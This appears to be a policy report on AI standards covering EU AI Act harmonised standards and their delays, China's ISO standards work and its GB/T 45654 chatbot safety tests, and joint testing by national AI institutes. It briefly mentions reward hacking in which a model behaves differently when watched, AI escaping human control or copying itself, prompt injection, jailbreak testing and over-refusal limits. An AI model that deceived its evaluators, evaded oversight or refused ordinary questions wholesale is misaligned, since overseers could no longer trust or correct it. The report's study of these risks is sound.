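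The presumption matters more than usual because the Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, assess their own products before sale, without an outside inspector. A vague standard would therefore leave a company to judge itself by its own criteria. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise they must go to an approved testing body.

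### Why the existing ISO standard did not qualify

JTC 21 might have saved considerable time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The European Commission examined that option and ruled it out. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the AI Act in their concepts of risk and the purpose of their management systems.

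ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the organization chooses the objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess how their systems affect people, but each company decides how much risk it will accept. A recruitment company could follow the standard and still tolerate a level of discrimination that the Act is meant to prevent.

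Article 2.4 of the WTO's agreement on technical barriers requires a government that departs from an international standard to make this sort of argument. The argument seems fairly strong, since it concerns the purpose of the law and not a preference for European methods. But companies that sell worldwide may end up maintaining one system for foreign customers and a stricter one for Article 17, because JTC 21 has put ISO/IEC 42001 forward separately, as an ordinary European standard without legal effect under the Act.

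Other ISO and IEC work still feeds into the European texts. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that the international subcommittee SC 42 had published or was developing by November 2025, about 20 of which overlapped with JTC 21's program for harmonised standards. This overlap gives a country that leads an ISO project some basis for claiming a role in EU compliance, as China has done for one of its projects.

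### A missed target and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by August 2025, a year before the high-risk duties were due to apply, but by mid-2025 they expected to adopt them in 2026. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, blames the delay on the number and complexity of the texts, the need for consensus in an exceptionally large committee, and a request that covers subjects that have no established practice. Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations are compatible, but the Commission also bears some responsibility, because it ordered the standards before the law was final and amended the order two years later.

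Smith points out that the EU has had the same trouble with other laws. Until the Commission cited harmonised standards for the cybersecurity of radio equipment in 2025, nearly every manufacturer had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. A revision of the cement standard has taken more than a decade.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every AI draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. These problems suggest that the August target was already out of reach. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes what the two bodies' governing technical boards called exceptional measures, adopted in October. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see them only for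 information and final comments. If the public enquiry went well, a draft could skip the formal vote. The boards set a new target of the last quarter of 2026.

CEN-CENELEC defended the plan as a balance between speed and inclusiveness, and the enquiry remains open to everyone. However, when a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments only in the next version. A flaw that a consumer group or a national organization points out could therefore remain in the version that companies use first. The Commission could still refuse to cite that version, but it would be under heavy pressure to have a standard ready.

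On November 19, 2025, the Commission also proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that would change the deadline for high-risk duties. These duties had been due to start on August 2, 2026. The proposal would start them six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and in any case by one of two fixed dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the reactions. Telecom companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, preferred fixed dates. BEUC, the European consumer organization, was concerned about the delay, and nonprofits that answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for any change to the timetable. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between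 €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

The European Parliament passed an amended text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The text, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets fixed dates for duties on high-risk AI. Those for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments remove machinery from this second group, because its makers now have to follow only their own sector's safety rules.

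Fixed dates are probably better for safety than the Commission's original idea of a start date that depended on the standards, which would have given companies represented in JTC 21 a reason to draft slowly. Now a late standard makes compliance harder for the companies themselves. The remaining danger is a second postponement, which industry will surely ask for if the standards are late again. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or deficient standards, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and said that it might issue guidance to fill the gap.

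### Where each standard stands

The table compares the plans that ETUC reported in December 2025 with the status on July 10, 2026, as reported in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Number | Plan in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Public enquiry until January 22 | Approved in formal vote; adopted July 12 |
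| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finish draft by mid-December | Public enquiry until July 30 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Start enquiry January 23 | Public enquiry until August 20 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Start enquiry February 11 | Not on the Danish list |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Rewrite by Christmas, after Commission criticism | Public enquiry until July 30 |
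| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft by early 2026 | With the Commission; enquiry planned for September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Working draft by early 2026 | With the Commission; enquiry planned for September |
| Computer vision: measuring accuracy | prEN 18281 | Comments on working draft | Enquiry over; committee handling comments |
| Computer vision: types of task | prEN 18288 | Comments on working draft | Public enquiry until July 16 |
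| Conformity assessment | not listed | Start enquiry by February | Not on the Danish list |

The Commission had cited none of these standards when it wrote to the Ombudsman in February. In July, Danish Standards said the Commission had yet to approve EN 18286, and there have been no reports of a citation since.

EN 18286 took almost six months from the end of its enquiry to adoption. At that pace, the risk management standard would be ready around mid-January 2027. An enquiry usually lasts about twelve weeks, so if the drafts on bias and data did go out in September, their enquiries would end around December and adoption would follow in mid-2027. That would leave the Commission about half a year to assess and cite them before the duties start. Drafts that skip the formal vote should move faster, but the late 2026 target seems unachievable for several subjects.

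Because of the delay, until December 2027 a company that sells software to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness has no duty under the AI Act to test it for accuracy or examine its training data for bias. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply. Companies and foreign regulators can already use EN 18286 and read the drafts, which have some technical substance. For example, prEN 18281 sets out how to measure the quality of a computer vision system's results. The request does not cover general-purpose models like those CAISSI tests in the United States. The Act has separate rules for them, which started to apply in August 2025.

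### Who writes the drafts

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not check this because the committee's agendas, minutes and experts' affiliations are confidential. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and require a balanced membership, as the Commission does for its own expert groups. The strongest part of its case is legal, since people normally have a right to know who writes their laws, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail.

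The European Commission answered that turning the Act into technical specifications takes expertise found largely in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The Commission's rules for expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and if applied to JTC 21 they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The Commission added that it does not know the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows it only which national organization appointed each one. It cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

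That survey is weak evidence. Its results are on a platform that outsiders cannot enter, and a headcount does not show who attends every meeting and writes the text. "Independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties. The Commission's point about expertise is better. It explains why companies should take part, but not why their names should be secret, since experts can declare their employers and still contribute.

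Smaller companies, unions and consumer groups also take part in JTC 21's work, so it is too simple to describe the committee as run by Big Tech. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is writing the risk management standard. In January 2023, it and the unions persuaded JTC 21 to set up a task group on inclusiveness, which a trade unionist has chaired since then. The task group surveys the committee's members and publishes the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by the time of the Commission's reply. Consumer representatives sit in every working group. About 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, including people from ETUC, the equality network Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights.

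These groups have much less money than the companies. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, to cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. They also cannot vote at the meetings they attend. Since a 2022 amendment, only national standards organizations decide on standards that the Commission has requested. The rule was meant to limit the power of multinationals, especially in the telecommunications body ETSI. A union therefore has to persuade national delegations one by one. At the international level, Hennessy and Mügge note, some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from ETUC and Small Business Standards to take part. This matters for AI because part of the European program starts from ISO and IEC texts.

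The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still urged it to press them for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions are not binding, and JTC 21's minutes are still confidential.

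### How much control the Commission has

Hennessy and Mügge rank the Commission's means of influencing standards bodies from hard to soft. Hard control comes from law. EU Regulation 1025/2012 gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI the exclusive right to write harmonised standards, and the EU could withdraw that right. Soft control includes funding, setting the agenda and convening the parties. ETSI's income from the EU and its partner states fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, without a public explanation. Hennessy and Mügge do not claim that this was a punishment, only that funding gives the Commission influence.

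Once the standards bodies have accepted a request, the Commission has no formal right to interfere in the content. According to the study, however, Commission officials have been unusually active in JTC 21, especially on fundamental rights. Two committee members said that officials also objected in JTC 21 and SC 42 when drafts conflicted with the AI Act. The researchers treat that claim with caution because all ten interviews were off the record and other scholars cannot check them. A Commission policymaker told them that people win arguments in a working group through knowledge of the subject, not political pressure.

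The study warns that heavy use of these powers could damage the legitimacy of European standards, which rests partly on their independence from government. In the case of AI, the Commission's most effective power seems to be a milder one, which is to refuse to cite a standard. Since late 2025 it has also assessed the requested AI standards before they go to public enquiry. The cybersecurity drafters rewrote their text after the Commission told them that their draft would not qualify. The Commission has therefore had considerable influence over the quality of the standards but very little over how quickly they are written.

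By October 2026 the European Commission had also proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the legal framework for European standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, which will probably take too long to affect the AI standards due before December 2027.

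### Free access and the income of ISO and IEC

National standards organizations sell copies of standards to finance their work, so a company may have to pay to learn how to comply with a law. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this arrangement by asking the Commission for access to four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in 2018, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021.

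On March 5, 2024, in Case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and the refusal. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in their disclosure (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024).

CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the judges had not followed their adviser, the Advocate General, who wanted to exclude harmonised standards from copyright. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), however, reported that the nonprofits' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system, because nobody would buy a document that the Commission has to give away. CEN and CENELEC are right about the law, since the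 right to read a document does not include the right to reprint it. But the lawyers have the better argument about revenue, because most customers want to read a standard and few need to republish it.

The Commission now gives access through a web page that requires an EU login. The system has gaps. In a decision on one request, the European Commission (2025) recounted that the applicant had received no answer within the legal time limit. When it did answer, in November 2024, the Commission said it held only the English cover and foreword of EN ISO 14020, a standard on environmental labels.

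The timing of access to standards is a problem for the AI Act. The Commission applies the ruling only to standards it has cited, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. It also considers minutes and drafts to be outside the ruling, and says releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest extends to such documents. A small company that wants to prepare with EN 18286 before the standard is cited therefore has no right to a free copy from the Commission.

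ISO and IEC have more at stake than the European bodies. Europe adopts many of their standards, and a free European copy competes with a text that they and their members sell worldwide. IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, warns that European and international standards could diverge because a paid ISO text can no longer easily become a free European one. It suggests that the Commission could make up the lost income. *Is it really all about the money?*, a journal article on the ruling, also expects profound consequences for the standards organizations and notes that the judges placed the Commission at the center of the system. More public money would keep the committees running but make them more dependent on the Commission.

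On December 6, 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they claim that the Commission should have consulted them before releasing their texts. They also claim that it never assessed whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, or whether disclosure would harm international relations. The case still seems to be pending, with no judgment reported two years later. Winning might not help ISO and IEC much, because all three complaints concern steps that the Commission left out. It could take those steps and release the same documents again.

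EN 18286 is safe from this dispute because JTC 21 wrote it in Europe. The AI standards that start from ISO and IEC texts are more exposed. The work on logging, for example, includes the draft ISO/IEC 24970. If ISO and IEC lost and then refused to let Europe adopt such texts, JTC 21 would have to write its own versions, and it already has too few experts for its current program.

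## China: from national committees to ISO

On November 24, 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees the country's technical standards, announced that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, breaks down the total. SAMR worked with companies and research institutes that led 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. It also coordinated 15 technical bodies that led 49 standards for particular industries, including manufacturing and city management. Officials describe this as a move from active participation to leadership. The significance of the total depends on what SAMR counted as a standard and what it meant by "led".

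### How a Chinese proposal becomes an ISO project

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which SAMR runs, holds the country's seat in ISO and IEC. Technical committees of companies, universities and government institutes write the national standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, does much of the work on AI standards. The prefix GB marks a mandatory standard, and GB/T marks a voluntary one. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

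A Chinese company that wants an international version of its method first has to get the support of the domestic committee that follows SC 42. SAC then submits a new work item proposal, a form that sets out the project's scope, justification, leader and target dates, with at least an outline of the text. The national bodies that participate in SC 42 have about twelve weeks to vote. The project starts if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five countries name experts to work on it, so a proposal that only China supports will fail.

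The project leader, usually the person the proposer nominated, edits the draft, keeps the schedule and suggests how to settle comments. Experts from other countries can challenge every clause, and ISO's rules require the leader to set national interests aside. The working draft becomes a committee draft, and the national bodies comment on it. The draft of a full international standard then goes to all ISO members for an enquiry and usually to a final vote before publication.

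One example is the guideline on generative AI risks that SAMR singled out in November. SAC filled in the form in April 2024 and named An Qing, of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as project leader. Its proposal, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), set January 2027 as the publication date. When the vote opened in October, ISO/IEC's ballot form of the same title (2024) still listed An as the proposed leader, but it named SC 42 itself as the proposer and gave a contact at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which runs SC 42's secretariat.

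Voting closed on January 22, 2025, and work began on February 12, according to *Information technology*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards body, shows that the committee draft reached the national bodies only in May 2026, nearly nine months behind schedule. ISO still lists the project at that stage, so publication in January 2027 now looks very unlikely. The project officially belongs to SC 42, and ISO has no formal category for a standard "led" by a country.

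### What SAMR counted

The Chinese reports make a more modest claim than the English one. In *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang, 2026), the SAMR official Sun Wei uses the word *yanzhi* (研制), which means research and drafting and does not imply that anything is finished. None of the press reports breaks the 78 projects down by stage. Some of the projects that Sun and other officials mentioned can still be sorted by stage, using details in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026) and a longer article, *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), in the overseas edition of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

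| Stage | Projects that officials named |
|---|---|
| Published | Data quality process for machine learning (ISO/IEC 5259-4); data framework and functions of city information models; predictive maintenance, Part 1; smart water management, general guidelines and data management |
| Under way | Affective computing, meaning software that detects emotions (final draft); generative AI risks (committee draft); AI for running smart cities (approved project); smart warehousing (approved project) |
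| Preliminary or proposed | Security of services that run large language models; interfaces for robots; eye-tracking; control by muscle signals; AI agents that blind people can use |

The officials named five or six published standards. The true number is probably higher, though a regulator that wants to impress would normally mention finished work first. SAMR does give totals for completed standards on other occasions. In February it reported that China had led the formulation and release of 285 international standards in 2025, across all fields from new energy to traditional medicine (Cheng, 2026, *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%*), so the lack of a total for AI is noticeable.

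Some of the projects are also only loosely related to AI. A standard for managing a water company's data, for example, may be useful to a utility that has no AI. The press reports also contain a second figure of 78, which is easy to confuse with the first. It refers to the Chinese national standards that SAMR and the industry ministry are having translated into 12 languages. No ISO committee has voted on those translations.

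China's posts in the committees are better evidence of influence. According to People's Daily, Chinese experts hold 155 registrations in SC 42, cover all of its working groups and chair two of the five. An expert who joins three groups presumably counts three times, so 155 registrations may represent far fewer people. But two chairs is a large share for one country, and a chair decides what the group discusses and when it has reached consensus.

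By its own measure, the government has achieved its aim. A 2024 standardization guide from the industry ministry and other agencies, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, set targets for 2026 that included taking part in writing more than 20 international standards. ISO also published 5259-4 in 2024, so the "AI Plus" plan of 2025 can't have caused the most successful project on the list.

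### The data quality standard in Europe

The most specific claim of foreign use concerns ISO/IEC 5259-4. According to Fu, CESI deputy head Fan Kefeng said at the November press conference that EU bodies had adopted the standard and that it was now an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. Two days later, the National Data Administration extended the claim to more than 30 European countries, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026).

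ISO/IEC 5259-4, published in July 2024, describes how an organization should manage the quality of the data it uses to train and evaluate AI. A company training software to read X-rays, for example, would first write down what images it needs, then check the images and their labels, correct the faults, confirm that the corrections worked and plan how to retire the data. The standard covers this process for several kinds of machine learning and has a chapter on labeling. It applies to organizations of any size or type and does not define specific services, platforms or tools.

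ETUC (2024) reported that the JTC 21 working group on engineering had voted to adopt the whole 5259 series directly as European standards. According to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), CEN approved Part 4 unchanged in May 2025, and the standards bodies of 34 countries had until that November to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The "more than 30 European countries" are presumably these 34, which include Türkiye, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the AI Act is not law.

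The part about compliance is much weaker. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists "None" under directives and regulations. The foreword to the European edition of 5259-4 does not mention the AI Act, whereas JTC 21's draft quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex linking it to the Act. A company that follows 5259-4 gets no presumption of conformity with the Act.

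JTC 21 is writing a different standard, prEN 18284, for the Act's rules on training data in Article 10. James Davenport, who chairs the responsible working group, outlined a June 2025 version in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It covers the governance of datasets, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use, with sections on poisoned data and the removal of bias. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard will also define measurements for qualities such as representativeness and completeness. An inspector checking whether a dataset contains enough women or enough older patients will need such measurements as well as a record of the company's process.

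The Commission has not given 5259-4 any role in assessing compliance, but "technical reference" is vague enough to be defensible. A European company may well organize its data work around the standard, and an inspector may find the company's records easier to follow as a result.

The National Data Administration also credited the text to a national committee on data standards, which first met in October 2024, three months after ISO published the standard. Experts who worked on the standard may have joined the committee later. Agencies evidently want a share of the credit, which is a reason to treat such announcements with caution.

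### Are the standards used abroad?

The People's Daily headline of December 1 translates as "China-led AI standards: are they being used overseas?" Kong Dechen's article answers this only in part, because apart from 5259-4 it describes preparations for use. SAMR has published foreign-language versions of 15 national standards, some in Khmer and Lao. Officials from Cambodia and Laos joined a declaration in Nanning, China, on standards for sustainable AI, and China has started joint standards projects with both countries. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of mostly Asian states, has included AI standards in its joint plan for 2026 and 2027. Chinese and Russian experts are studying how to test the abilities of large language models.

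Kong's article names no foreign company, regulator or purchasing office that applies any of the standards. Convincing evidence of use abroad would be a foreign law that cites one of them, a tender that requires one, or certificates issued to companies outside China. Sun told the newspaper that Chinese companies still have considerable difficulty with certification and trade abroad because other countries' laws and standards differ. That difficulty should be shrinking if the 78 standards were already in wide use.

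Some of the projects could also conflict with foreign law. Fan expects the affective computing standards to improve customer service, humanoid robots and cars. But since February 2025 the AI Act has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, and an ISO standard doesn't override that ban.

China has good reason to take the slower route through SC 42. A published ISO standard still has a better chance of being adopted abroad than a translated Chinese one, because the WTO rule on technical regulations favors international standards.

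### Standards as a way to spread technology

Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, three researchers in Finland, explain the strategy as a way to get Chinese technology used in other countries. Their paper, *Strategic technology competition revisited*, examines China's policy documents on AI standards and argues that a great power now gains more from having its technology adopted internationally than from invention alone. Standards help because a customer who builds on one is reluctant to switch. Chinese officials have long repeated a saying that first-tier companies set standards, second-tier companies develop technology and third-tier companies sell products.

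In 2003 China planned to require every wireless device sold there to include WAPI, its own wireless security standard. The United States and others called this a trade barrier, and the dispute nearly went to the WTO. China backed down, and its consumers use Wi-Fi, though Chinese government offices must still use WAPI. The size of the Chinese market was not enough to make foreign companies accept a Chinese standard. Zhu and colleagues find that the government has since left more to companies, promoted open-source AI and directed more of its diplomacy toward developing countries. They warn against treating the Chinese state as all-powerful and think weakness in basic AI research still limits how far Chinese firms can set standards through the market.

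This explanation is plausible for smart warehousing and for the standards on how AI agents connect to one another, where a supplier whose products already match the text would have a head start. It fits 5259-4 poorly, because that standard defines no particular tool or platform and so can't do much to help a supplier sell one. Prestige and committee experience are better explanations for that project.

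Washington also sees a contest. In its 2025 Action Plan it promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and CAISI's mandate calls for American dominance in standards. The best American argument is that SAMR itself says it organizes the companies that lead these projects, so experts who are supposed to speak for themselves may be carrying out government policy. Chinese officials can reply that no text passes without the votes of many other countries and that an American institute runs SC 42's secretariat. They can also point to the 2023 US standards strategy, which analysts at a Chinese government think tank called "high-intensity government intervention".

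American policy has had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues write that Chinese proposals now meet more skepticism in international bodies, but that Trump's confrontational treatment of allies has made American standards less obviously preferable. The ballot on the generative AI guideline closed two days after Trump took office, and the project went ahead. Sun says that American industry responded to the warehousing proposal. Companies that want their products to fit a future standard have a reason to join the work, whoever proposed it.

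### What Chinese safety standards test

The Chinese standard with the most practical effect on AI safety has not gone through ISO. GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, sets security requirements for generative AI services. It is formally voluntary, but a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the authorities expect the company to meet the standard.

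The standard grew out of a technical document that the national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued in February 2024. Both list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight kinds of violation of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, support for secession and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The second group covers discrimination, the third business violations such as copyright infringement, and the fourth harm to individuals, including their privacy and health. The last group concerns accuracy and reliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

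The 2024 document added numerical requirements to the list. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and a set that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The 5% limit is meant to stop a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive subject.

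Some of these tests have clear equivalents elsewhere. JTC 21 is writing a standard on bias, and any regulator of medical software cares about wrong answers. A 90% pass mark is reasonable for ordinary faults but too lax for rare, catastrophic ones, because a model could fail 100 questions out of 1,000 and still pass. The list of 31 risks also includes no test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, which are the first things CAISI looks for. The 2024 document did tell companies, in general terms, to watch for such uses and for AI that can deceive people or copy itself.

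TC260 took these dangers more seriously in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025. The framework discusses AI that spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and AI that escapes human control, and it grades risks on five levels. It is guidance and does not set pass-or-fail tests for models.

| Document | Political content | Hazards that other countries also test for | Pass mark |
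|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654 | Subversion, secession, damage to the national image | Discrimination, privacy, unreliable answers | Yes |
| Framework 2.0 | Use of AI to interfere in a country's affairs or social order | Weapons knowledge, cyberattacks, loss of control | No |
| Outline of the ISO guideline | Agreement with "mainstream social values" | Weapons knowledge, malware, deception, prompt injection | No |

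This division complicates China's proposal for countries to recognize each other's safety assessments. A pass under GB/T 45654 combines political loyalty with privacy and accuracy, so a foreign regulator would need separate scores for each risk. Even then, it would know nothing about weapons or hacking.

### The proposed international guideline

The outline for the generative AI guideline, an ISO working document, is closer to the concerns of Western AI safety researchers than the domestic standard is. One objective is to avoid catastrophic threats from AI-generated knowledge. The outline mentions easier access to information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and systems that can already find security weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Another objective, human autonomy, covers "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn higher rewards by behaving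 differently when people are watching. The outline also covers emotional manipulation, encouragement of self-harm, privacy, bias and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input.

The political element is a single line in the objective on accuracy, which requires generated content to align with "mainstream social values and objective laws". A Chinese official could read it as a reference to socialist values, and another government could use it to justify its own censorship. It is also in tension with two other parts of the outline, a warning against "value lock-in" and a call for content that reflects the various preferences in a society. The outline dates from the proposal stage, and the working group's experts may have since removed the line.

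The guideline could make safety norms easier to adopt, especially in countries without an AI institute. According to the proposal, existing ISO standards do not identify who is responsible for each risk of generative AI. The outline assigns much of the responsibility for malicious users to the companies that offer a service, because model developers can do little to manage such users. That division is debatable for open-weight models, since people can use them without a service provider.

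Its effect would be limited even if SC 42 finished on time. SAC asked for a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still in development. The text offers guidance on analyzing and treating risks but requires no test or score. Chinese officials also seem to have domestic users in mind. Jia Yijun, an expert at CESI, told People's Daily that Chinese developers could apply the guideline directly in product development, content review, model testing and compliance work.

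China has since proposed a companion standard on security for services that run large language models. It would cover prompt injection, the poisoning of the text a model works from, and leaks of data between customers. These are ordinary engineering problems for every cloud company, and the Chinese press's description of the proposal contains nothing political.

Countries that distrust the Chinese proposals can seek changes to them from inside the committee. The British standards body, BSI, accepts public comments on the generative AI guideline. Any national body that takes part in SC 42 can ask the working group to delete the guideline's line on social values and keep its warning about weapons.

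## Shared tests: national AI institutes and ISO testing standards

The guideline on generative AI risks that China proposed to ISO contains no test, so a government that adopts it will still need a way to measure models. National AI institutes, such as the NIST center in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, exist to do that. If other countries accepted one institute's results, a developer could avoid repeating the same evaluation in every market, and a country without a laboratory could rely on another's work. World trade rules already favor accepting foreign results for products tested by an equivalent procedure, but equivalence is hard to show for AI. In 2024, for example, three institutes gave one model the same reading test and got scores ranging from 73 to 83.

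### Who belongs to the network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement describes the members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

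The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the United States had done with its own institute, CAISI, six months earlier. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), a British minister described the work as a way to build public trust in AI. But according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

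China is the most important country outside the network, though India and Brazil are not members either. Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models, and the network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute taking part. Members have a serious reason to keep China out, because they compare methods for testing hacking skills, and a rival's security services could learn where the tests are weak. But China's absence leaves neither side much reason to believe the other's results. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two governments are moving further apart, and an invitation to Beijing seems very unlikely while NIST describes the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. China therefore has no place in the network to argue for its proposal that countries recognize each other's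 safety assessments, which the institutes would have to carry out.

### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises. They were meant to improve testing methods more than to rate the models.

| | Pilot, October–November 2024 | Language exercise, June 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | All members except the US | All members except the US |
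| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two others for hacking |
| Languages | English, with one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests about privacy, crime and intellectual property, and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
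| Who ran the tests | All three institutes; the US alone ran the 14-language test | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking |

The pilot is the most direct evidence on recognition, because three institutes ran the same tests on the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4% correct answers and the British team 94.8%, but Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on how long the model could reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose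 to 96.2%.

The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. None of the three teams made a mistake, but they prompted the model differently and got different scores. The British team gave basic instructions and got 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent time tuning its instructions to the test, and got 82.7. If a regulator required a score of 80, the model would pass with the American team's method and fail with the other two.

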